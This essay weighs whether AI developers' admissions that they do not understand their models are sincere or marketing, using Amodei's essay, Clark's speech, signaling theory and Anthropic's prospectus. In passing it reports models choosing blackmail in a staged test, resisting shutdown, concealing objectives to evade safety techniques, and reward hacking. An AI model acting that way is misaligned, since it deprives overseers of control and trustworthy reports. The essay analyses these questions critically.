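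The technical literature supports Amodei's admission and is, if anything, more pessimistic. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders whose patterns never become active, duplicate one another, or change when researchers retrain the tool from a different random start. The last fault is worrying because a pattern that depends on the random start may come from the tool rather than the model. They also list false confidence, based on a partial or mistaken understanding, among the risks of interpretability research. Amodei was more optimistic, writing that he felt the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

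Amodei exaggerated in one place, where he called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. He could more easily defend the narrower claim that engineers have usually understood the machines they built.

Other passages would be odd in a campaign to frighten people. Fifteen months before the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions. He called the arguments that they might "vague" and "theoretical", and said he could sympathise with people who found them laughably unconvincing. In a footnote he added that, contrary to what advocates claimed, truly compelling evidence of the dangers of autonomous AI did not yet exist.

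### What Amodei asked for

Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use its own research commercially to "create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value an explanation for a decision, and that rivals who disliked this should invest more themselves. He had already described one possible market, mortgage lending, where some laws require lenders to explain their decisions and so rule out a model nobody can explain.

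Amodei did hope to profit, but by making models less opaque, since he regarded opacity as one reason customers stay away. The hype account implies instead that Anthropic would gain by keeping its models mysterious. The essay still advertises Anthropic as further along than other companies with a problem he says everyone has.

He asked governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He did not think governments should require companies to examine their models with interpretability tools, because nobody yet knew what such a law should demand. This was less than his alarm might suggest, but unlike the cigarette makers, he was asking for a law as well as for more research.

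Amodei also wanted the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let democracies "spend" part of it on making interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. This argument is the weakest part of the essay. Amodei had long favoured these restrictions on other grounds, and they hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. He also doubted that companies in democratic countries would slow down to deal with risks, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thought even truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown "just barely possible". If he is right, these companies would be unlikely to use the lead as he hoped.

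### The target for 2027

Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay he said he would bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool, a sort of brain scan for AI, within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035). The company was therefore aiming for a date well before the one he felt confident about. He explained the hurry by saying that systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027.

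By late 2026 the field had moved towards the target but was not close to it. In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said it was unclear whether interpretability would be useful enough to substantially inform how models are trained and tested. By August 2026 some developers were using it to supplement their tests of alignment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also says it is unclear whether the techniques offer practical value that other methods do not. In November Barez and colleagues still doubted that current methods were adequate for the most important failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and warned that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them could widen.

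These assessments cover the whole field, and Anthropic may be ahead of it. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment testing at the company, warned in September 2026 that auditing was getting hard. He would hardly have said so if Anthropic had a tool that reliably caught most problems.

The target is also hard to score, because nobody can say that a tool detects most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Developers can get around this by planting the problems themselves. Amodei described an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. If Anthropic planted a hundred flaws and its investigators found ninety, it could publish that detection rate along with the number of false alarms. Planted flaws may be easier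 to find than those that arise by themselves, so the rate would probably overstate how well the tool works, but outsiders could still track it from year to year.

On a generous reading, Anthropic has until the end of 2027 to meet its target. Missing it would not show that Amodei's admission was insincere, since it would mean that the problem was at least as hard as he had said. But it would make his company's sale of stronger models in the meantime more awkward, because he had called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful models work.

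### Clark's creature

Jack Clark gave the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) at a conference in Berkeley in the autumn of 2025 and then published the text in his newsletter. He recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He called the technology "a real and mysterious creature" and denied that it was a simple, predictable machine.

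Apart from the imagery, Clark's claim is much like Amodei's, that developers grow these systems and do not fully understand them. He cited the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, which reported a jump in signs that the model could tell what situation it was in. He also said he could not rule out that future systems would want a say in how their successors are designed, although today's do not.

Critics of mystification object to the imagery, with good reason. Clark told his audience that they were "guaranteed to lose" if they believed the creature wasn't real, which treats doubt about his metaphor as a danger to humanity. He also compared a model that shows awareness of itself to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer. But a language model, unlike a hammer, is trained on a great deal of writing about AI, so it is less surprising that it can describe itself as an AI.

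Clark's best example also weakens his case. In 2016 he and Amodei, both then at OpenAI, wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled one spot, crashing and catching fire, because it could keep hitting a target there that earned points. Clark sees the same problem in today's language models. The problem is real, but the boat's designers rewarded points when they wanted it to win races, and anyone who knows this can explain its behaviour without examining the program's weights.

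Clark added a note to the published text saying that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware or only act like a person. Either way, he wrote, something is happening inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict, and he finds that frightening. He could have made this argument without calling AI a creature. Reporters naturally quoted the vivid phrase, and Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) used it to explain what Sacks was replying to. People who knew the speech only from such quotations would probably not have learned that Clark had set aside the question of self-awareness.

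The end of the speech supports the view that Clark was being candid. He wanted people to tell AI companies what worried them and demand information about it. He said those worried about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, and those worried about children's safety should force them to monitor for harm and report what they find. To people worried about models with the wrong goals, he said, "Force us to publish details on this."

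A company that wanted to use the mystery of its models to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to make that request. A sceptic may still ask why Anthropic waited to be forced, when it left many questions in that year's transparency index unanswered as proprietary. A likely reason is that a law would bind its rivals too, while disclosing alone would give them an advantage. Even so, Clark was offering less than he seemed to, because Anthropic could have published some of these details the next day without a law.

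### Regulatory capture

On 14 October Sacks replied to Clark on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

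Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry rather than the public. Large companies can benefit even from strict rules, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. If a law required every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on tests and paperwork, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it on complying. A company earning $7 billion, Anthropic's annual rate when Sacks wrote, would spend less than a tenth of one per cent. If fear of AI produced such a law, it would cost Anthropic relatively little and shut out many potential competitors.

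Whether Anthropic was doing this depends on which rules it backed. Amodei set out several of them a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025).

| Measure | Anthropic's position | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety protocols | Supported it, and proposed an early version of its exemption for smaller firms | Developers with revenue of $500 million or more, including Anthropic |
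| A ten-year ban on state AI laws | Opposed it; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | State governments, which could not have regulated AI |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Supported them | Chinese AI developers and American chip makers |

SB 53 does not fit Sacks's account well, because a start-up with $10 million in revenue pays nothing under it. Sacks was also wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for state regulation, because 99 senators refused to stop the states from legislating.

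The charge is stronger when it concerns larger rivals. Anthropic had published a safety framework since 2023, so a law that made everyone publish one required little new work from it and obliged competitors to catch up. Limits on chip sales hurt Chinese competitors more directly. These advantages are real, but a company would also gain them if it adopted a practice because it thought the practice was right and then wanted others to follow. The rule should be judged on whether publishing safety protocols is useful to the public.

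The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reported that Amodei had defended Anthropic's approach in a post on X, saying the company tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. Sacks answered that an AI agency would work like the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would have to wait for approval. Kahn thought that big restaurant chains probably do cope with food safety rules more easily than small cafés, but that the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is sensible, though a licence to release a model could burden a small developer far more than SB 53 does, and an exemption written in 2025 does not guarantee one in a later law.

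### What the quarrel cost Anthropic

If candour harms a company, a company that remains candid is more likely to be sincere. The hostility was certainly real. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that frustration with the company had been building for months. Amodei's statement suggests that he wanted the quarrel to end. He praised Vice President JD Vance, listed the government's uses of Claude, and mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. A company that had picked the fight for publicity would have had less reason to do this.

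Anthropic also gained allies. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, came to its defence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). On 2 December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that it was the fourth most valuable private company in the world (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and by August its annual revenue rate had reportedly risen to $65 billion.

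These figures don't show whether the quarrel helped or hurt Anthropic. Demand for its coding tools explains much of the growth, and the company might have grown as fast or faster if Clark had kept quiet. The figures do show that Anthropic could withstand any harm the quarrel did, which weakens the argument that only a sincere company would have accepted that harm.

Customers' doubts are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. A bank cannot use an unexplainable model for mortgages whether or not Amodei writes about the problem, so its refusal results from the opacity and not from his admission. The admission may put off a few more buyers, but it puts them off every developer's models, while only the developer who speaks gets credit for frankness.

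Investors seem to think that the warnings hurt business. In August, the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast that Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI, and that this dislike had contributed to opposition to new data centres. He wanted Amodei to present AI more positively. Amodei answered that the public's distrust had other causes, and that the fairest criticism of the companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Baker could be wrong about what moves public opinion, but if frightening talk were reliably good marketing, it would be odd for an investor to object to it.

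### When a speaker has a motive

Sacks's charge is about Anthropic's motives. Even if he is right about them, Anthropic's statements could still be true, just as a baker who says that people need to eat is right despite having an interest in saying so.

The point can be made more exactly. Suppose the evidence from outside the companies makes it nine times as likely that nobody can explain the models as that somebody can. When a company then says that it cannot explain them, a listener should multiply those odds by

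P(statement | true) ÷ P(statement | false)

which is the chance that the company would say this if it were true, divided by the chance that it would say it if it were false. If pleading ignorance is so good for business that the company would do it either way, the ratio is 1, and the odds remain nine to one. A strong motive can thus make a company's word worthless as evidence, but it leaves all the other evidence where it was. The odds would fall only if the company were more likely to plead ignorance when it did understand its models than when it didn't.

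In his reply to Sacks, Amodei addressed some critics' accusations that Claude was politically biased. He said that models learn from their data in ways that are "not yet well-understood" and that developers never fully control what they produce. This was convenient to say that week, but it was also true, and Sacks had put his name to much the same claim in July. Amodei could not use it to avoid the question, because researchers can measure bias without explaining it. He cited two studies that had measured it, one of them from a conservative think tank.

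Sacks also has an interest, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in start-ups tend to dislike regulation. Anyone who dismisses Clark's warnings because Anthropic could profit from them should dismiss Sacks's complaint for the same reason, but would learn nothing about AI or SB 53 from dismissing either.

But evidence that Clark is candid does not answer the critics who care about the effects of what he says. He can be sincere, and right that nobody fully understands these systems, and his listeners can still come away believing that Anthropic has built something alive. If the speech frightened a legislator into writing a law that made every developer wait for a licence, the law would harm small companies however honest Clark had been.

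## How an observer can tell what a statement is doing

An observer learns little from finding that a company has a motive to claim ignorance, because the company may still be telling the truth. It is more useful to ask what a sincere company would do that an insincere one would find hard or unprofitable. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and bargainers, and several of their results apply to AI developers.

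### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Most admissions of ignorance are what economists call cheap talk, statements a speaker can make without penalty whether or not they are true. Cheap talk can still be informative. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station usually gets a true answer, because the stranger has nothing to gain from a false one. Listeners learn less when the speaker's interests differ from theirs.

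In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much less information gets through when the speaker and the listener want different things. Applied to AI, their model has a developer that knows how powerful its product is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a buyer who has to guess. The buyer wants the guess to be right, and the developer wants it to be 0.1 too high. If the buyer believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to every one. The buyer would learn to subtract it, the developer would exaggerate more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

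The buyer can still believe a vaguer statement. Suppose that every level of power is equally likely, and that each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the guess and the one it wants. The developer can then credibly say whether its product lies above or below

½ − 2b

where b is the exaggeration it would like. With b at 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. A buyer who hears "below" guesses 0.15, and one who hears "above" guesses 0.65. A developer whose product is exactly at 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing either word. Developers on either side of the line prefer the true one. If b reaches 0.25, the line reaches zero and the buyer learns nothing from the developer's words.

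This suggests an innocent reason why many admissions are vague. A chief executive whose interests differ somewhat from the audience's can be credible only on broad claims, such as that a model is powerful or poorly understood. But a broad claim should not change anyone's mind much. In the example, "above" covers 70 per cent of the scale. To make listeners believe a more exact claim, the speaker has to either give them a way to check it or accept a loss that a liar would not accept.

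### Costly signals

In 1973 Michael Spence used the job market to describe how such a price works. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and any other worker 1. Schooling teaches nothing useful but comes more easily to the able, so an amount y costs them y/2 and costs anyone else y. If employers pay 2 to people with at least a certain amount y* and 1 to everyone else, getting that much schooling raises a worker's pay by 1. Less able workers won't get it if y* is more than 1, and able workers will if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and employers are right to treat schooling as a sign of ability.

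Schooling works as a signal here because it is a greater burden for one group than for the other. If the burden were equal, both groups would get it or neither would. A delayed release can work similarly. A developer that believes its model could cause a disaster loses sales by waiting, but it also avoids the disaster it fears. A developer that thinks its model is harmless loses the same sales without that benefit, so it has less reason to wait unless it gains something else from the delay.

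American courts normally exclude what an absent person said outside the courtroom, because nobody can cross-examine that person. They make an exception for a statement against interest, one so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the parts of a statement that hurt the speaker, since people often mix damaging truths with convenient falsehoods. Readers can divide a company's announcement in the same way. In Sam Altman's post about Astra, the admission that nobody understands the consequences of AI adds no credibility to the claim that the model was a significant step forward. The admission itself gains little credibility, because making it did OpenAI no obvious harm.

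Diplomats have the same difficulty, because governments doubt one another's threats and assurances. The political science study *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people cannot credibly reveal what they know when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. In 2023, CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied the study's four mechanisms to AI.

A developer can signal sincerity in four ways. It can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs, for example by building test facilities whose price it will never recover. It can accept instalment costs, which continue over time, for example by agreeing to lasting verification of its systems. Or it can pay a reducible cost, which it may later earn back. CSET counts investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. Anthropic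 hopes to sell explainable models to banks, so its interpretability research is a weaker signal of sincerity than the same spending would be if it had no commercial use.

CSET also compared two AI companies. It thought that OpenAI's frank system card for GPT-4 had made less of an impression than the company's rush to release ChatGPT a few months earlier. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so this criticism did not come from a competitor. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until a rival released a similar product, which CSET considered a credible sign of restraint. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, but partly made up for that loss by gaining a reputation for caution, which it has used ever since.

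A company can also seem to have bound itself while keeping the right to change its commitments. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, gives the example of Anthropic's apparent promise in 2023 to pause. One critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". But according to the essay, the original text implied the pause without promising it outright, and reserved a right to revise the commitments if other developers declined to match them. Anyone who had read that clause in 2023 would have given the promise less weight and been less surprised in 2026.

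### A worked example with invented numbers

An observer can combine these ideas using a likelihood ratio, the kind of ratio used earlier to weigh a company's word as evidence. Here it compares sincere speakers with insincere ones. All the percentages in this example are invented because nobody has measured them.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer's talk about its mysterious model is a warning or marketing. The odds are 1 to 1. The developer then says in public that it does not fully understand the model. If 90 per cent of sincere developers would say this and 70 per cent of insincere ones would too, the ratio is

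0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.29

The odds become 1.29 to 1, or a probability of about 56 per cent that the statement is a warning, so the observer has learned only a little.

The developer then delays the model's release at some expense. Suppose 40 per cent of sincere developers would do this and 10 per cent of insincere ones. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise to about 5.14 to 1 and the probability of "warning" rises to about 84 per cent. The delay changes the odds more than the admission does, even though most sincere developers would not delay. If the developer had not delayed, the ratio would have been 0.6 ÷ 0.9, and the probability would have fallen to about 46 per cent.

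The result depends on the observer's initial estimate. A sceptic who starts with a 20 per cent probability that the statement is a warning would reach only 56 per cent after seeing both the admission and the delay. Two reasonable people can therefore watch the same company and disagree, though each new piece of evidence should move them in the same direction.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group, so that sincere developers who make the admission are no more likely to delay a release than other sincere developers, and likewise for insincere ones. This is probably false, since a company that delays a release will usually explain why. If every developer that delayed also made the admission, the two together would be four times as likely from a sincere developer as from an insincere one, and the probability of sincerity would be 80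 per cent, the same as with the delay alone.

The error is small in that case, but it grows when an observer counts the same thing repeatedly. If a chief executive makes the same admission in ten interviews, an observer who multiplies by the ratio of 1.29 for each one will put the probability of "warning" at over 92 per cent. But a person who has said something once is likely to say it again, sincere or not, so the observer learns almost nothing from the other nine interviews. The same applies to ten employees of one company who have all learned to talk about AI in the same way.

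The example also treats "warning" and "marketing" as mutually exclusive, although a sincere warning can attract customers too. The 84 per cent is best read as the probability that the developer is sincere. An observer can separately estimate how likely the statement is to help sales. If there is an 84 per cent chance that the statement is sincere and a 70 per cent chance that it helps sales, there is at least a 54 per cent chance that both are true.

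### Seven tests

Each test below checks for something that a sincere developer is more likely to provide than an insincere one. None is decisive, and several overlap.

An admission of ignorance is more informative when it is specific. Almost any developer would agree that it does not understand everything, so an observer learns little from hearing it say so. A developer that names the gap, for example by saying what share of a model's concepts it has identified, makes a claim that could be wrong. In Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, Josh Marshall offers one way to apply this test. He reads alarming reports by ignoring what an AI agent supposedly wanted or planned and asking only what the program did. If a report still contains something surprising, it is specific enough to be worth investigating. Using this method, Marshall concluded that agents do often behave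 in ways their programmers can't predict.

An observer can ask whether outsiders could check the statement, because a lie is riskier to tell when others can expose it. Outsiders with access to a model can test claims about its abilities, and they can challenge the claim that nobody can explain a model by explaining one. Nobody can check a claim about what AI will do to the world in twenty years, so even a sincere one may deserve little weight on the speaker's word alone.

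An observer can check whether the admission limits the company's own claims. If a developer says it does not know whether its model's high test score comes from memorised answers, buyers should trust the score less, so the admission is close to a statement against interest. If it says it does not know how its model became so brilliant, the admission assumes that the model is brilliant.

An observer can check whether a company has risked or lost anything by acting on its stated concerns. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Department of War designated the company a national security risk.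 A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The refusal is hard to see as a mere publicity exercise, though some customers may have admired it. It is evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers seriously, but because it concerns what other people may do with the models, it does not confirm any particular admission that the company does not understand them.

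An observer can check whether a company did what its admission called for, since it may spend money on something that has little to do with the gap it admitted. A reader commenting on *How scary is Claude Mythos*, an essay about Anthropic's model, asked whether the company meant to correct a fault in the model's safety training, and thought that disclosing it was not enough. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the revised policy obliges the company to argue that a release is safe but lets the company decide what counts as a good argument, so a determined developer can always convince itself.

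One test is whether the statement invites scrutiny, since a developer with something to hide would prefer that nobody look. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework asking governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators, and keep disclosing results and incidents. This is a stronger invitation than a general call for debate, but its value depends on how developers choose reviewers, what access they give them and what they redact from published reports. Anthropic's own policy has separate sections on each. A reviewer whom the company picks, and who sees only what it chooses to show, may miss the most important problems.

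An observer can check whether a company says the same thing to investors, courts, regulators and customers. Customers want a capable product, investors want growth, and a court may be lenient towards a company that could not have foreseen a harm. Telling them all the same thing will usually disappoint at least one, but a company that adjusts its story for each will contradict itself somewhere. Critics of Anthropic have already compared its statements in this way. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a critic's argument that the company had committed in writing to sound the alarm, or push for a pause, if the evidence on controlling AI turned out badly. Its leaders meanwhile expressed strong optimism in public that AI could be controlled.

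### What Anthropic told its investors

A share prospectus is a good place to apply the last test because a company can owe heavy damages for misleading people in it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement or misleading omission in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has passed judgment on its accuracy.

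Long lists of risks are common in such filings, so the presence of a warning is weak evidence of sincerity. Comparing its wording with what the company's leaders say elsewhere is more revealing.

Before the filing, The State of AI, a news website, argued that talking about existential risk had done Anthropic unusually little harm for five years because it helped distinguish the company from its rivals. A prospectus would be different because the company's officers and directors had to sign it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would phrase it.

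The lawyers included the danger in the prospectus but stated it more mildly than some of Anthropic's people had. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In September Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and estimated the chance at above 10 per cent within the decade. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share the concern. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He has followed Anthropic closely for years and wants it to take more drastic action, so he was likely to notice any softening. But the prospectus is compatible with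 what Amodei and Hubinger said, because it does not deny the risk, and a company can't easily adopt one executive's guess as its official figure.

The prospectus is as frank on some technical points as anything Anthropic says in public. Nolan quotes its warning that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Hubinger had publicly said much the same when he wrote that auditing was getting hard. Anthropic also warns in the filing that Claude now writes much of the company's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. These passages are specific and don't flatter the product, and they pass the seventh test better than the general language about humanity.

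Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that models might resist shutdown or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company presented this as a concern about advanced future systems and did not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Yet Anthropic had itself published a system card describing the experiment in which Claude Opus 4 usually chose blackmail. The company can defend the prospectus's wording, because the experiment was a staged scenario with two options and nobody has reported Claude blackmailing a customer. Still, someone who read only the prospectus would think the behaviour more hypothetical than someone who read the system card. The difference can also matter legally, because American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described something as a mere possibility when it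 had already happened.

Anthropic has also told both the public and investors that it does not know whether its models have, or could develop, some form of sentience. This uncertainty can make a chatbot sound more remarkable to the public, but the prospectus lists it as a commercial risk because governments or campaigners might demand that the company treat its models differently. IBTimes UK reports that the filing even mentions accusations of "digital slavery". Anthropic warns investors that the uncertainty could cost them money, which is some evidence that it does not raise the question only to make Claude more attractive.

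The greatest tension is over the speed of development. In September, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents "closing the loop", in which AI systems help to build their successors, as the core of the business plan, and says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. These positions are consistent, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. But an investor would expect Anthropic to go as fast as it can, while a member of the public might not. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

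The filing also shows how far Anthropic has limited its own freedom to act. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. But the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This may protect the company from shareholders who want to cut safety spending, but it also means that outsiders depend on the founders' intentions, which the tests are meant to assess.

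None of this frightened investors away. Anthropic had hoped to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it sold them for $83, and that they ended their first day of trading, 19 November, at $97.17, although technology shares had been falling for weeks. That does not show that the warnings attracted buyers, because investors had heard them for years and nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without them. The price is also weak evidence of what investors think of the greatest danger. As Mowshowitz noted, if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically. An investor who expects extinction cannot profit from being right, so investors have little reason to take the possibility into account.

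Nobody can yet make the same comparison for OpenAI. It submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June and said it had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By 20 November it was not planning to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. When the prospectus appears, readers can check whether OpenAI describes the danger of its agents to investors as plainly as it did after the Hugging Face attack.

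### The tests applied to five statements

The table applies the tests to five statements from earlier sections: Sundar Pichai's black-box remark on 60 Minutes, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's reply that it could not correct a false date of birth, OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement about Astra, and Amodei's admission in an essay that developers do not understand their own creations.

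| Test | Pichai, 2023 | Mythos Preview, 2026 | False birthday, 2024 | "Cannot rule out", 2026 | Amodei's essay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, on other companies' models | Partly at first, more after AISI's tests | Partly; regulators accepted the difficulty | Partly; OpenAI set the threshold and ran many of the tests | Partly, on public models |
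| Limits the company's claims? | Yes alone, no beside the Bengali story | Partly | Yes, on accuracy | No, it made Astra sound stronger | Yes |
| Costs something? | Little | Yes, with publicity in return | No, it saved OpenAI a correction | Yes | Little |
| Conduct follows? | No visible change | Yes, until a stronger model followed | Partly, and later | Yes | Partly |
| Invites scrutiny? | Not directly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
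| Same to other audiences? | Unclear | Broadly, in the prospectus | Yes, to several regulators | Unclear until OpenAI's prospectus is public | Broadly, in milder words |

Counting the "yes" entries would be a misleading way to rank the speakers, because some tests give stronger evidence than others and the answers depend on the occasion. A chief executive answering a television interviewer, whether sincere or not, has little chance to do anything that requires a sacrifice, so Pichai's poor results there are weak evidence about whether he meant what he said. The same results would count more against a formal announcement that a company had months to prepare.

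OpenAI's reply about the false birthday shows that a specific, consistent admission can still serve the company that makes it. The limitation was real, but citing it spared OpenAI the work the complainant wanted. An observer can test a statement like this by asking whether outsiders can check the excuse and whether the company looks for another remedy. The Canadian regulators checked OpenAI's excuse, and the company's later use of web searches was a partial remedy.

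"Cannot rule out" fails the third test, but it is harder to dismiss as empty talk when the company restricts its own engineers. Amodei's essay required little sacrifice from him, but it was detailed enough for readers to check whether he was wrong. The announcement of Mythos Preview falls in between, because it came with a real restriction on sales but also brought a great deal of free publicity. An observer judging whether the danger was real should give more weight to AISI's results than to the restriction.

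### Where the tests fail

A costly sign of sincerity can also be profitable. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). An early version of the prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, said the company believed "the market will reward" secure and trustworthy AI. If that is right, safety spending is partly an investment, and an insincere company would also make it. Marshall makes a similar point about a slowdown in Talking Points Memo, arguing that a pause would help the leading laboratories keep their lead and spare them expensive research with uncertain returns while they prepared to sell shares. Marshall still does not think people should dismiss the safety concerns.

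In the invented example, if a delay brought enough publicity that 30 per cent of insincere developers would choose it, instead of 10 per cent, its likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.33. After the admission and the delay, the probability of "warning" would be about 63 per cent instead of 84. Observers should therefore estimate what a company gained from a sacrifice as well as what it gave up. A statement can also be credible when the speaker gives up nothing. A retired scientist may have nothing to lose by speaking, but having nothing to gain either is a good reason to believe them.

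Outsiders often can't tell whether a company gave anything up. A developer may say it is delaying a model for safety when the model was too slow or too expensive to sell anyway, and only its staff and records could show which reason came first. Full disclosure would make this easier to check, but it could also do harm. Publishing the flaws that Mythos Preview found would have helped attackers, and explaining how a monitor works could help an agent avoid it. CSET lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security among the drawbacks of costly signals, and warns that signals can be noisy enough to confuse some audiences.

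Companies can also learn to pass the tests. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is meant to indicate, and raises the question of how a signal's meaning changes when people have bad incentives. If journalists began to praise specific admissions, communications departments would write specific admissions. Companies might routinely invite outside evaluators, but choose friendly ones and give them narrow contracts. Observers would then need to check things that are harder to stage, such as whether an evaluator has ever published a finding that delayed a release.

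The most serious difficulty is that the tests mostly measure whether a speaker is sincere, and an insincere warning can still be true. An observer who distrusts the company therefore still has to decide whether to act on its warning.

The cost of ignoring a warning can be much larger than the cost of acting on it. If a danger has probability p and would do harm H, a precaution that removes it is worth taking when

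p × H > C

where C is what the precaution costs. With invented figures of 100 for the harm and 5 for the precaution, it is worth paying for if the danger has more than a 5 per cent chance of being real. Someone could doubt every AI company's motives and still conclude from outside evidence that the danger passes that threshold. The calculation can also go the other way. A licensing system that shut out small developers would cost a great deal more than a security check, and people should want better evidence before they paid for it.

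The public argument in September 2026 mostly skipped this step. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump called the AI leaders' concerns "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called the fears a "distraction", though he added that if the laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Outsiders could investigate whether the laboratories can contain them. Evaluators with access to a laboratory can try to break out of its test environments and report what happened, and their findings would be useful whether or not the laboratory's chief executive had exaggerated.
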